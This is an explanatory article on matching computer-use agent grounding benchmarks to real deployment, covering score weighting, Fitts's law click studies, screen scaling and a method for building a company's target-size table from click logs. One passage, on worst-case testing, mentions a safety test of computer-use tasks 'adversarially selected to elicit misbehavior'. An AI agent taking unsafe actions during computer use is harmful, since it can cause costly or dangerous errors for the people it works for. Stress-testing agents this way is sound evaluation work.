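# Matching the difficulty of computer-use benchmarks to the tasks agents meet in deployment

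## What a benchmark score assumes about the work an agent will do

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its screen. It looks at a screenshot, clicks or types, and repeats this with each new screenshot until it judges the work done or runs out of time. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists filling out online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar among the jobs such an agent can take over. Anyone who builds or buys an agent wants to know beforehand how often it will do these jobs correctly. The usual evidence is its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks.

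A benchmark score is nearly always an average over one particular mix of tasks. The mix in an office can be very different. When it is, the score can be a very poor forecast of an agent's performance there, and it can also rank two agents in the wrong order.

### Clicks and whole tasks

*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), an article by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gives an example that helps to distinguish the two main kinds of test. An agent has to enter the June total in cell C5 of a spreadsheet and save the file. It clicks at the coordinates (210, 237), types 200 and presses Enter.

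Some benchmarks test only grounding, which means turning an instruction, such as "select cell C5", into the right point to click on a screenshot. They consist of many separate items, each with a screenshot, an instruction and a target. A human annotator draws a rectangle around the target, which is the interface element, or part of one, that the click has to land on. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as correct if the model's point falls inside the rectangle. If a model returns a box instead of a point, it uses the centre of the box. At least two annotators reviewed every item to check that the instruction fitted only one element and that the rectangle covered only the part that responds to a click.

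This scoring penalizes every miss equally, whether the click lands one pixel outside the rectangle or on the far side of the screen, and whether it hits empty space or "Delete".

The other kind of test scores only the final result. In the spreadsheet example, a grading program that uses no AI model opens the saved file and checks that C5 holds 200 and that the other cells are unchanged. An agent that misses the cell can see from the next screenshot that nothing happened, click again and still get full marks, while an agent that clicks accurately can fail by typing the wrong number. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of openly released computer-use models, treats grounding and completing whole tasks as two capabilities and evaluates them separately. Grounding requires one prediction from a fixed screenshot, whereas each action in a whole task changes the state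 of the software that the agent has to deal with next.

Whole-task tests are closer to what a user cares about, but single-click (grounding) tests are still useful. A pass or fail at the end of a task gives little idea of what went wrong, and as Dong (2026) points out in *OSWorld-Pro*, an agent that mistypes needs a different repair from one that misclicks. Whole-task graders also make mistakes. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. Finally, some software is awkward to test with whole tasks. Li and colleagues left planning and execution out of ScreenSpot-Pro because the licences of its professional programs posed legal risks, whereas a grounding test needs only a picture of the program.

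### The weights inside an average

Suppose a grounding benchmark has 100 items, of which 80 are tiny toolbar icons and 20 are ordinary buttons. Agent A hits 40 icons and all 20 buttons, for a score of 60. Agent B looks clearly better because it hits 56 icons and 18 buttons, for a score of 74.

Now an office gives each agent 100 clicks to make, 90 on ordinary buttons and 10 on tiny icons. If both agents keep their hit rates from the test, A lands 95 clicks and B lands 88, so A makes fewer than half as many mistakes at work even though it scored lower on the benchmark.

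Neither agent changed between the two cases. A plain average takes the accuracy on each kind of item, multiplies it by that kind's share of the items, and adds up the results. Those shares are weights, and whoever collected the items set them, often without thinking of it as a choice. The benchmark distribution is the share of a benchmark's items that falls into each kind: 80% icons and 20% buttons in the example. The deployment distribution is how often each kind occurs when agents do real work, here 10% and 90%. (The example also assumes that an agent hits a button at work as reliably as a similar button in the test. That is a separate assumption and it can fail for its own reasons.)

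Papers in this field sometimes state how they weight the parts of a benchmark. *BiGrounder* (2026), which presents a method for training grounding models, notes that its "Avg." column weights each part by its number of examples, so it may differ from the plain mean of the parts. This practice is standard and a reasonable way to summarize results, but it means that each part counts according to how many examples someone managed to collect for it.

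The 1,581 items in ScreenSpot-Pro come from professional programs, office software and three operating systems. Vivado, a program for designing circuits, supplies 80 of them, Word 84 and Excel 64, so Vivado counts for more than Excel in the overall score. Very few workplaces have that mix of work, though a chip designer might think Vivado should count for even more.

The mix of text and icon targets in a benchmark can have a large effect on the score. OS-Atlas-7B, the best model Li and colleagues tested at the time, hit 28.1% of the targets that carry text and 4.0% of the icons without any. Its overall score was 18.9%, because a little over three-fifths of the targets carry text. With nine text targets for every icon, the model would have scored about 26% at the same hit rates.

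However, the weights given to different categories of target matter only to the extent that accuracy varies between them. *GUI-Lens* (2026) presents a method that has a model look at successively smaller crops of the screenshot, and reports its accuracy on six categories of target in ScreenSpot-v2, a test made up of ordinary phone, desktop and web screens. All six results lie between 94.8% and 98.3%, with an unweighted mean of 96.7% and a published average of 96.8%. Reweighting the categories can't move the score outside that range, so a reader who cares only about these kinds of target has little reason to worry about the mix. The mix could still matter if one of the categories includes a sub-group, such as very small icons, on which the method does much worse.

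An adversarially hard item is one that somebody wrote or kept because some model fails it. Artificial Analysis tried this while developing its office tasks, making them harder until a model failed. ScreenSpot-Pro's collectors instead looked for demanding software and large screens, and they describe no step in which they discarded items that models got right. Scores on items chosen this way are still some evidence of how well a model handles professional software. When items are included because a model failed them, their number depends on how long someone searched and which model they tested, and it has no particular connection to how often users will encounter such items.

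### Four uses of a score

People use benchmark scores for at least four purposes, and a mix of items that suits one purpose may not suit another.

Someone forecasting an agent's performance in deployment needs a benchmark whose distribution matches the deployment distribution, or needs to know both distributions well enough to correct for the difference. Most items in a matching benchmark will be routine. If agents hit 97% of their targets in deployment, a good forecasting benchmark should also give 97%, and a score that high is not a flaw. The benchmark needs hundreds of items to distinguish an agent that hits 97% from one that hits 99%, and those items must not have been filtered according to which ones models fail.

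Ranking agents is less demanding in one respect. If one agent beats another on every kind of item, it stays ahead however the items are weighted, even if the benchmark's mix of items is quite wrong. The order can change with the weights when each agent is better at something, as with A and B above. Items that every agent gets right do not separate them, so benchmark builders look for harder ones, and the ranking then depends on whatever those harder items have in common. In Artificial Analysis' office benchmark, the order of the top four models depends on two of the 52 tasks, both of which involve following a drawn line. The four models score between 99.5% and 100% on the other 50. A company whose staff never trace lines should probably treat the four as tied and choose on price.

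A developer looking for weaknesses to train on has nearly the opposite needs from a forecaster. Items the model already gets right are of little use to the developer, who needs many failures, with enough of each kind to show a pattern, even if that kind is rare in practice. *ScreenHaystack* (2026) inserts an artificial target into a high-resolution screenshot, moves it around a grid of 40 by 40 positions, and maps how often the model hits it at each one. Positions where accuracy drops below 80% count as "blind zones". The map is useful for finding where the model fails, but the average over the whole grid would be a poor forecast because no real program spreads its buttons evenly over the screen. A representative sample is a poor way to find rare failures, since 1,000 clicks will contain, on average, just one example of a target that turns up once in a thousand clicks, and a developer will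 learn almost nothing from one example.

The last use is bounding the worst case, which matters where a single wrong action could be expensive or dangerous. For this, the tester should search for tasks likely to cause failures instead of drawing a representative sample, which would probably contain none of the worst cases because they are so rare. OpenAI, for instance, reports a safety test of computer-use tasks "adversarially selected to elicit misbehavior". A failure on such a test proves that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary use, and the test's failure rate may be far higher than any customer sees. A pass supports a bound only if the test tasks are at least as bad as anything the agent will meet, which won't be true if the search missed the worst cases.

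None of this is a problem when the people who publish a score and the people who read it have the same use in mind. In practice, people tend to use a single number for all four purposes. A laboratory announces its percentage on a hard grounding test, and a buyer treats it as a forecast, a journalist as a ranking, and someone else as a measure of how far the technology is from being safe to run unsupervised.

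### From ScreenSpot to ScreenSpot-Pro

The best-known grounding tests belong to the ScreenSpot family, and each new test had a different mix of targets. Kanzhi Cheng and colleagues introduced ScreenSpot in 2024. According to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026), it has 1,272 instructions across mobile, desktop and web screens, and ScreenSpot-v2 is a corrected and re-annotated version with the same number of instructions.

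Li and colleagues thought ScreenSpot was too easy and somewhat artificial, since many of its images are cropped from larger screens, which makes the targets relatively large. For ScreenSpot-Pro, first posted in January 2025, they asked people with at least five years' experience of a program to record items during their regular work, as far as possible. They favored screens with resolutions above 1920 by 1080, captured both displays when someone used two, and turned off monitor scaling, which enlarges text and buttons on high-resolution screens. These choices make the targets smaller relative to the image. The average target covers 0.07% of the image in ScreenSpot-Pro and 2.01% in ScreenSpot. On a 1920 by 1080 image, those shares would correspond to squares about 38 and 204 pixels wide.

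OS-Atlas-7B's 18.9% was the best score for a model working alone when the benchmark came out. Li and colleagues raised it to 48.1% by having GPT-4o suggest which regions of the screen to search. Scores have risen quickly since then. *MHVF* (2026), a paper on another search method, lists published results from 31.0% for an early zooming technique to 87.9% for GUI-Lens with GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra without tools, compared with 76.9% for its own GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

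The words "without tools" are worth keeping when quoting any of these scores. *Section 6* (2026), an online summary of Anthropic's published capability results for its Mythos Preview model, lists 79.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro without tools and 92.8% with Python. That difference is about as large as the gap between successive model generations.

GUI-Lens with GPT-5.5 appears to have the highest published score on ScreenSpot-v2 as of late 2026, at 96.8%, which is 1.5 points above the strongest earlier result it lists. Scores on both tests have little room left to rise, so newer benchmarks have turned to other sources of difficulty. *GlassGround* (2026), which tests grounding on physical screens seen through wearable cameras, mentions recent benchmarks that vary the target's position, cover part of a window, or change the layout and the wording of the instruction.

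Smaller models still score very differently on the two tests. *Seg2Click* (2026) reports 94.10% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 55.22% on ScreenSpot-Pro for its largest model. That model beats the strongest published results in its comparison by 1.60 points on the ordinary screens of ScreenSpot-v2 and by 7.52 points on the dense professional screens of ScreenSpot-Pro. Which of those gaps should matter to a buyer depends on the targets the buyer's own agents will click, which the item counts in these benchmarks don't measure.

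## Measuring the sizes and layouts of the targets people really click

The obvious place to start is with the people who do the work now. An agent that takes over someone's invoices will mostly see the same screens and need the same buttons, unless it can call the program directly. Researchers in human-computer interaction have logged everyday clicks since at least 2005, but most of them were studying how long pointing takes, so anyone interested in target sizes has to extract them from data collected for that purpose.

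### Fitts's law

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed that the time needed to reach a target depends on how far away it is relative to its size. The usual form today is

ID = log2(D/W + 1)

where D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and ID is the "index of difficulty", measured in bits. The average time for the movement is then a + b × ID, where a and b depend on the person and the pointing device.

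Suppose the cursor is 620 pixels from a button 20 pixels wide. D/W is 31, so the difficulty is log2(31 + 1), or 5 bits. If the cursor starts only 20 pixels away, D/W is 1 and the difficulty is 1 bit. *Fitts' Law in the Wild* (Chapuis, Blanch and Beaudouin-Lafon, 2007) fitted the law to everyday mouse and touchpad use and got average values of 627 milliseconds for a and 174 milliseconds per bit for b. At those values, the long movement takes about 1.5 seconds and the short one about 0.8.

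A button 40 pixels wide and 1,240 pixels away also comes to 5 bits. You therefore can't work out how large the targets were from a chart of how difficult somebody's clicks were, so you need data on the sizes themselves.

The law is also wrong for very small targets. It predicts that a 2-pixel target 62 pixels away is as hard to hit as a 20-pixel target 620 pixels away. But *Small Targets* (Chapuis and Dragicevic, 2008) points out that performance drops sharply once targets shrink below 4 or 5 pixels. In one experiment it cites, people using a pen instead of a mouse missed a 1-pixel target more than ten times in a row in a quarter of the trials.

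Chapuis and Dragicevic ran their own experiment with twelve volunteers and targets that started at 1 to 8 pixels wide. They enlarged the targets on the screen, in the hand movement required, or in both. Visual size mattered about as much as hand precision. They also found that a correction Welford proposed in 1969, subtracting a constant for hand tremor from W before dividing, worked well. If that constant were 1 pixel, the difficulty of the 2-pixel target would rise from 5 bits to almost 6, while that of the 20-pixel target would rise only from 5 to 5.07.

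For people, a pixel more or less matters a great deal on the smallest targets and hardly at all on larger ones. Unfortunately, the field data are also weakest for the smallest targets. Agents have no hand tremor and may not have trouble at the same sizes as people.

### Two million mouse movements

Chapuis and colleagues ran logging software in the background on 24 people's computers for several weeks to several months. Nine people used Linux and fifteen used Macs. The software recorded the cursor's path, every button press, and the position and size of the windows. Where the system made it available, it also recorded the type and dimensions of the interface element under the cursor at each click.

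The researchers split this stream into separate movements and looked only at those that ended with a button press. They set the start of each movement at the last pause that was longer than 300 milliseconds and more than 10 pixels from the click. A movement therefore includes brief hesitations on the way and the wait just before clicking, when people often seem to be checking that they have the right target.

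This gave 2,129,523 movements, and the researchers knew the target for 470,458 (22%) of them. They measured each target by its shorter side, because that side mostly determines how hard a long, thin button is to hit. Most targets had a shorter side of about 20 pixels, which is typical of buttons, title bars and scroll bars.

The distribution of movement difficulty had two peaks, near 1 bit and near 5 bits. The two example movements above, to a 20-pixel button from 20 and from 620 pixels away, fall on those peaks. Menus probably account for part of the lower peak, since a pop-up menu opens right next to the cursor.

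Drags made up 16% of left-button actions on the Macs and 18% on Linux. A benchmark made only of single clicks leaves out drags, which need an accurate point at each end. People also took about 170 milliseconds longer over the small buttons that close or minimize a window than over its title bar, even after allowing for the difference in size and shape. Most of the extra time came after the cursor had stopped, just before the click. Chapuis and colleagues think this is because closing a window is harder to undo than moving it. It would make sense for a log to record what kind of element each click hit, so that researchers can later give more weight to clicks where a mistake would be serious.

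### The clicks that are missing

The 22% of movements with a known target over-represent Macs, so they are not a random sample of all movements. At the start of the study, the Linux software could identify elements only in programs built with one toolkit. Adding up the published figures for each computer set-up gives a known target for 12% of Linux movements and 42% of Mac movements. The Macs therefore supplied about a third of all movements but nearly two-thirds of the known targets, and one Mac user alone supplied almost a fifth of them.

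Text is a bigger problem. When someone clicks in a document, the system reports the whole text area as the element clicked. That area may be many hundreds of pixels across, but the person was aiming between two letters. Chapuis and colleagues sensibly left these clicks out. They say that real use probably involves more difficult movements than their tools could register. Chapuis and Dragicevic note that selecting text and resizing windows both require hitting something only a few pixels wide. People who edit documents for a living select text throughout the day.

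The study also counts every click as a hit, because it treats whatever was under the cursor as the target. If a user aims at a tiny icon, misses by five pixels and clicks the toolbar next to it, the study counts the toolbar as the target. If the user then nudges the cursor onto the icon and clicks again, the icon still doesn't appear in the data, because the study drops movements shorter than 10 pixels.

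All of this leads to an undercount of small targets, possibly a large one. Suppose that 5% of the known targets had a short side under 10 pixels (an invented figure). The true share would be about 1% if none of the unknown targets were that small, and 79% if all of them were. Both extremes are implausible, but if even one in five of the unknown targets were that small, the true share would be about 17%, more than three times the share among the known targets.

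The 24 people whose clicks were logged were all expert computer users, mostly students, engineers or colleagues of the researchers. A hospital receptionist uses quite different software. The logging also began in early 2005, before most offices had moved their work into the browser and before high-resolution screens were common. Targets may have grown since then, because designers now have to design for touch as well as the mouse, or they may have shrunk in programs that pack more controls into one window. I suspect both have happened, depending on the program, but we can't check that with the 2007 data.

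### Later field studies

In *Exploring Fitts' Law in Web Browsing*, Zheng and Wang logged 1,047 visitors to an internet forum, but their main analysis rests on only 5,270 movements, or about five per person. They kept only clicks on text links and assigned every link the same size of 17 pixels, the height of the font, so their results can't show how target sizes vary. They found that Fitts's law describes averages very well (the correlation is above 98%) but single movements badly, with actual times differing from predicted ones by 46% on average.

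The 17-pixel figure is still a useful reminder that the most common target on such a site is short and wide. A link 17 pixels high and 100 pixels long has more than four times the area of a button 20 pixels square, but its short side is smaller, so which target counts as larger depends on the measure.

In *Input Observer*, Evans and Wobbrock (2011) set out to fix two of the worst gaps, the unknown target sizes and the unrecorded misses. They expected to get the dimensions of about 74% of screen elements from the operating system's accessibility interface, through which programs describe their buttons and fields to screen readers and similar tools. For the rest, they planned to crop the screen image around each click and pay people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to mark the target's edges and judge whether the click had hit it.

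The full study followed in 2012. According to Zheng and Wang, it did use crowd workers to measure target sizes and errors, and it found that people point about as well in everyday use as they do in the laboratory. To get results of that quality, Evans and Wobbrock used only about 11% of their pointing data. Such strict filtering is reasonable for measuring how well people point, but it would be a bad way to find out what they click, because the movements that remain are likely to be clean ones towards well-defined objects.

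In a 2012 study that Zheng and Wang also summarize, Gajos and colleagues recorded 18 participants and trained a classifier to separate deliberate movements from distracted ones. This raises a similar difficulty, because someone who stops halfway to answer the phone still clicks the button, and an agent that takes over the job will have to click it too. A count of targets should therefore keep the clicks that end distracted movements.

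For *100,000,000 Taps*, Henze, Rukzio and Boll published an Android game in which players touch circles as they appear. They collected 120,626,225 touches from 91,731 installations, enough to work out error rates for different target sizes and screen positions. Henze and Boll's *It does not Fitts my data!* used a phone game to collect 5,359,650 small pointing tasks and found only a very weak correlation with Fitts's law. The 120 million touches on circles are less useful than the logs of 24 people at work for finding out what people click, because the researchers chose the circles' sizes and positions, just as the makers of a benchmark choose its items.

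### What is on the screen and what people click

Scanning screens automatically takes much less effort than logging people's clicks. For WebUI, for instance, a crawler saved about 400,000 web pages along with data on their elements. A scan like this can cover far more software than any log and is a good way to find out which target sizes exist.

A count of the controls on a screen doesn't show which ones people use. Suppose a mail program displays 60 controls, of which 50 are small icons and ten are large buttons. If 70% of clicks are on the large buttons, the small icons make up 83% of the controls but only 30% of the clicks. A benchmark built by sampling controls at random would give the icons nearly three times the weight they have in actual use.

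Mind2Web, a collection of more than 2,000 tasks on 137 websites, comes closer to what a forecaster needs. People carried out the tasks while a tool recorded the elements they used, so its target sizes come from elements that somebody had a reason to click. But annotators made up the tasks, so a flight booking invented for the data set counts as much as a form that an office fills in 200 times a day.

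The official rules on target size are a worse guide than either. Version 2.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) sets a minimum of 24 by 24 CSS pixels, the units in which browsers lay out a page. Apple recommends at least 44 by 44 points for touch, and Google recommends 48 by 48 density-independent pixels on Android. Designers are supposed to follow these rules so that people with large fingers or unsteady hands can use the software, but nobody arrived at the sizes by counting clicks.

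Real software often breaks guidelines on minimum target size. Large studies of Android apps have found touch targets below the recommended size, and both the 20-pixel targets in the 2007 logs and the 17-pixel forum links would fail a 24-pixel test applied without exceptions. WCAG does allow exceptions, such as links inside a sentence and small targets with enough empty space around them. Even if every designer complied, we couldn't tell from a minimum size whether most clicks go to buttons of 25 pixels or 250.

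The area that responds to a touch is often larger than the visible icon. A small bin icon, for example, may sit in the middle of a 48-unit target. Someone who measures only the icon in a screenshot will wrongly conclude that the app breaks the size rule, and will overestimate how hard the target is to hit.

### How crowded the surroundings are

Clicking a 20-pixel button alone in a dialog box is a different task from clicking a 20-pixel icon in a row of thirty. Researchers call the other clickable elements near a target distractors. Most laboratory tests of Fitts's law showed a single target on a blank background, with no distractors.

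Blanch and Ortega (2011), in *Benchmarking Pointing Techniques with Distractors*, added the density of distractors to the test as a single extra factor. The experimenter chooses this density and the target's distance and size, and their method then fixes how the distractors are distributed. They added density because many techniques for faster pointing change how the cursor behaves according to where the possible targets are, so a technique that works well on an empty screen may be useless on a full one. They compared five existing techniques and found that the extended test brought out differences between them. They also proposed a preliminary version of Fitts's law that takes density into account.

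*DynaSpot* (Chapuis, Labrune and Pietriga, 2009) gives an example of such a contrast. It compares an ordinary cursor with the "bubble cursor", which always expands until it takes in the nearest target, and with DynaSpot, whose active area grows as the cursor speeds up, to a maximum of 16 or 32 pixels. Twelve volunteers made 19,440 recorded selections of circles between 8 and 32 pixels wide. With no distractors on the way to the target, DynaSpot was faster than the bubble cursor in most of the conditions where both made the target effectively the same size. With a crowded path, the bubble cursor was faster wherever it made the target effectively larger. Choosing the better cursor therefore requires knowing how crowded the user's screen is, and the same difficulty arises with the two agents and their icons and buttons.

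Crowding the path to the target with distractors slowed people down when they used the ordinary cursor, but it had no significant effect on how often they missed across all the techniques. Four other distractors surrounded the target in every condition, including the one with an empty path, at a gap between half and twice the target's width.

A target can be crowded in at least two ways, so it seems best to record both the gap to its nearest neighbour and the number of clickable elements in the area around it. "OK" and "Cancel" side by side in a dialog box have a small gap but hardly any neighbours, while a date in a calendar is surrounded by dozens of similar cells.

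Dividing the number of elements on a screen by its area is a poor measure of how crowded targets are, because real interfaces are uneven. The DynaSpot paper, citing earlier work by Baudisch and colleagues, describes clusters of small targets as common. A drawing program with 40 icons in one toolbar and a large blank canvas has a low average density, but every click on the toolbar has other icons close by. The 2007 logs can't be used to measure this crowding, since they record the element under the cursor but not the elements around it. Crowding around the targets people really click seems to be the least well measured quantity in this area.

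### Converting between pixels

A figure like "20 pixels" is ambiguous. Programs lay out their buttons in logical units, such as CSS pixels or Apple's points. The operating system multiplies these by a scaling factor to get the physical pixels of the display, which are usually what a screenshot contains. The software around an agent may then shrink the screenshot before the model receives it. The width that reaches the model is

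logical width × scaling factor × (image width ÷ screen width)

with the screen width in physical pixels. For a button of 20 by 20 logical units, this gives:

| Screen | Scaling | Width in the screenshot | Share of the screen | Width if the image is shrunk to 1280 across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 100% | 20 px | 0.019% | 13.3 px |
| 2560 × 1440 | 100% | 20 px | 0.011% | 10.0 px |
| 3840 × 2160 | 100% | 20 px | 0.005% | 6.7 px |
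| 3840 × 2160 | 200% | 40 px | 0.019% | 13.3 px |

The share in the first row is 400 pixels divided by 2,073,600. The third screen has four times as many pixels, so the same button takes up a quarter as much of the screen, and after shrinking it is less than 7 pixels wide. With scaling on, both figures return to their first-screen values. A single display setting can therefore halve the width of every target an agent has to click. ScreenSpot-Pro's collectors turned scaling off, so their high-resolution screens are like the one in the third row. Many people with such a screen leave scaling on because they couldn't comfortably read the text otherwise.

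The average target in ScreenSpot-Pro covers 0.07% of the screen, which on a 1920 by 1080 display is the area of an ordinary button 20 pixels high and 73 pixels wide. The average in the older ScreenSpot is 2.01%, and a 20-pixel-high button with that area would be wider than the screen. On this evidence ScreenSpot looks further from ordinary desktop work than ScreenSpot-Pro does, although people often treat ScreenSpot as the easy, everyday test.

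That comparison is rough. A few large targets can raise an average a lot, so the typical ScreenSpot-Pro target may be much smaller than 0.07% of the image. The percentage also doesn't show the target's shape or the effect of shrinking a very large image. The best single measure for comparing a benchmark with real work is probably the length of the target's short side in the image the model receives, with the long side also recorded.

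### Building the table from click logs

None of the published data can substitute for a particular company's deployment distribution. A company can make its own table of target sizes and layouts from a few weeks of logs, and the studies above can help it avoid the worst mistakes.

1. **Choose the people and the jobs.** Log the people who do the work that the agent is going to take over, including jobs that only come up at the end of the month. If an agent is already doing some of this work on trial, log it as well.

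2. **Record every press.** Save its time and position, whether it was a click, a double click or part of a drag, the screen's resolution and scaling factor, and a screenshot from just before the press (a menu may be gone a moment later). Save the rectangles and types that the accessibility interface reports for the element and its neighbours. Screenshots of office work are full of customers' details, so the company should get consent, restrict access and delete the images once it has the measurements.

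3. **Find the real target.** The accessibility interface is a start. Hurst, Hudson and Mankoff tested it on 1,355 targets in eight popular applications, and it identified 74% of them correctly. Adding computer vision and machine learning raised this to 89%. But even a complete list of elements would not be enough, as Dixon, Fogarty and Wobbrock (2012), in *A General-Purpose Target-Aware Pointing Enhancement Using Pixel-Level Analysis of Graphical Interfaces*, explain. The interface gives the value of a slider but not the position of its handle, and it is unclear what the "target" is in a text field, a calendar or a drawing. A workable rule is to take the region in which a click would have had the same result. For placing a cursor in text, this is the strip from the middle of one letter to the middle of the next, perhaps 8 pixels wide. People can mark these regions by hand on a random sample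 of the doubtful clicks. If they mark 200 out of 2,000, each marked click counts as ten.

4. **Deal with misses.** When a click misses and the user corrects it, enter the intended target once and discard the accidental one. Keep very short corrective movements, which the 2007 study dropped.

5. **Measure size and crowding.** Convert the short and long sides to pixels in the image that the model will receive. Then measure the gap to the nearest other clickable element, and count the clickable elements within a fixed distance, say 100 pixels.

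6. **Sort the clicks into bins.** Use narrow size bins for small targets and wide ones for large targets. Two or three levels of crowding are plenty at first, since every extra level spreads the same clicks over more cells.

7. **Weight by the planned work.** If invoices make up 10% of the logged clicks but will make up half of the agent's clicks, each invoice click should count five times and each of the others five-ninths. Otherwise the table will mostly describe whoever happened to click most during the study.

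The result for a single company might look like this. The shares are invented, and a target is "crowded" if the gap to its nearest neighbour is smaller than the target's short side.

| Short side in the model's image | Crowded | Not crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Under 8 px | 3% | 1% |
| 8 to under 16 px | 14% | 10% |
| 16 to under 32 px | 22% | 25% |
| 32 px or more | 5% | 12% |

These cells add up to 92%. The other 8% are clicks whose target nobody could determine, and they should stay in the table as a separate entry. Leaving them out and rescaling the rest would assume that they resemble the targets the company could measure, and the experience with text suggests they don't. The share of targets under 8 pixels is between 4% and 12%, depending on how many of the undetermined ones are that small.

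The table also has ordinary sampling error. With 1,000 independent clicks, a cell with a true share of 5% would usually come out between about 3.6% and 6.4%. Clicks by the same person are not independent, though, because that person keeps using the same few programs. If n clicks come from people who each made m of them, and two clicks by the same person have a correlation of r, they are worth about

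n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent clicks. Even with a correlation of only 0.05, 1,000 clicks from ten people are worth about 168 independent ones, and the range for the 5% cell widens to between 1.6% and 8.4%. The same number of clicks from forty people is worth about 455. A company that can afford forty person-days of logging should therefore log forty people for a day each, spread over the month, before it logs four people for two working weeks.

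## Finding how agent accuracy depends on the target

To forecast an agent's accuracy, we need both a table of the targets people click and the agent's hit rate on each kind of target. We can measure the hit rate on benchmarks, since every item has a known target and each attempt is marked right or wrong. It is hard to decide which properties of the target to record. Recording too few puts very easy and very hard items in the same bin, while recording too many leaves most bins nearly empty.

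### What carries over from people to models

In Fitts's law, the distance to the target matters as much as its size, but distance should matter very little when an agent makes a single click. The model outputs coordinates such as (210, 237), and the software puts the cursor there at once, wherever it was before. The target's position on the screen can still matter, because some models have blind zones.

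Drags are an exception, since the agent has to judge how far to move. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,910 short tasks covering 97 types of web control, such as date pickers and sliders. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a server's load meter to 42%. The scale was about 100 pixels long, so each pixel was worth about one percentage point. The agent found the right bar on its first step, then made smaller and smaller adjustments and ran out of time at about 28%. A person needed about two actions to set a slider with two handles, but the agents succeeded at only 39.9% of those tasks.

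Small targets are hard for models too. *MedSPOT* (Shakeel, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which tests grounding in medical imaging software, attributes this partly to how models process images. Most models cut the image into square patches and summarize each patch as a whole. If the target is smaller than a patch, the model can locate it roughly but perhaps not exactly. The model also writes the click's coordinates digit by digit, and one wrong digit can move the click by 100 pixels.

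Shrinking the screenshot makes this worse. Li and colleagues mention that the grounding model UGround accepts images of up to 1344 by 1344 pixels and that the older QwenVL works at 448 by 448. A button 20 pixels wide on an unscaled screen 3840 pixels wide would shrink to just over 2 pixels wide in QwenVL's image.

Crowding and neighbours that look like the target also carry over. One ComponentBench page has three very similar small tables (Orders, Invoices and Payouts), and the agent has to filter only the invoices. The difficulty is picking the right one of three similar sets of controls.

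Guan and colleagues gave agents the same tasks in several forms. In one, the agent saw only the screenshot and clicked by coordinates. In another, it also received a text list of the page's elements and chose from it. Moderate clutter lowered the pass rate by 14.3 percentage points with coordinates but by only 0.2 points with the list, so it evidently made the target harder to pick out visually without making the tasks harder in other ways. Compact spacing lowered the pass rate by 13.6 points with coordinates and 4.5 with the list, which suggests that it also made the tasks a little harder in other ways.

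### How large the targets are in each benchmark

Benchmark papers describe target size in different ways, and some barely describe it. The most common measure is the share of the image that the target covers. The table below gives this share for several tests, along with the side length of a square that would cover the same share of a 1920 by 1080 screen.

*Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSWorld-G, a set of 564 items on screenshots from earlier agents' attempts at desktop tasks. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (Feizi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) introduced GroundCUA, a training set that covers 87 programs, 83 of them taken from UI-Vision, an existing benchmark of desktop software. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test with separate suites for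 spreadsheets, text and professional programs.

| Test or data set | What the figure describes | Share of the image | Side of an equal square at 1920 × 1080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot | Mean target | 2.01% | 204 px |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | Corrected version of ScreenSpot | Probably about 2% | About 200 px |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Mean target | 0.07% | 38 px |
| OSWorld-G | No comparable figure | – | – |
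| UI-Vision | No comparable figure (GroundCUA is the nearest guide) | – | – |
| GroundCUA | Mean of all labelled elements | 0.13% | 52 px |
| PointerBench-Sheets | Median target | 0.215% | 67 px |
| PointerBench-Pro | Median target | 0.129% | 52 px |
| PointerBench-Text | Median target | 0.029% | 24 px |

All rows give target size as a share of the screen, but some report the mean and others the median, so small differences between rows mean little. Suppose a test has nine icons that each cover 0.05% of the screen and one panel that covers 2%. The mean target covers 0.245% and the median target 0.05%. This test looks easier than PointerBench-Sheets by its mean and harder than PointerBench-Pro by its median.

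GroundCUA's annotators labelled every visible element on each screen, whether or not anybody clicked it, so the 0.13% describes what is on display and not what people use. Complete labels are useful for measuring crowding, though. GroundCUA has 64 labelled elements per screen on average and as many as 542, while the other training sets that Feizi and colleagues list have between 3 and 14. Most of those were collected automatically, which tends to miss small icons. Anyone who measures crowding with an automatic tool should check a few screens by hand, because the count could be several times too low.

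Area also leaves out a target's shape, which matters most when the target is very thin. The dividers between spreadsheet columns, for example, are 1 to 3 pixels wide in PointerBench's 1024 by 768 images. Sacco and colleagues therefore plot width and height separately, and it would help to do the same for other benchmarks.

How closely each of these tests matches ordinary work depends on the display as well as the program. Xie and colleagues criticize ScreenSpot-Pro for "extreme resolutions that rarely occur in typical computing environments", and took OSWorld-G's screenshots at 720p and 1080p. Their criticism is fair for most offices but applies less to a design studio with two large monitors.

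### Accuracy by size within one benchmark

ScreenSpot-Pro is harder than ScreenSpot-v2 and has smaller targets, but its software is also more specialized, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of target size. Comparing large and small targets within one benchmark is better.

In 2025, Li and colleagues plotted the accuracy of four models (SeeClick, OS-Atlas, UGround and Qwen2-VL) on the ordinary screens of ScreenSpot-v2 against the target's share of the image, on a logarithmic scale. All four were less accurate on smaller targets.

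These curves are good evidence that size mattered for models of that generation, but their numbers are too old to use in a forecast today. The best published result on ScreenSpot-v2 is now 96.8%, so a current curve must be nearly flat over most of the range. Forecasters need to measure where it starts to fall, and how steeply, using the agent they plan to deploy. The small targets in the test may also differ from the large ones in other ways, for example by including more icons.

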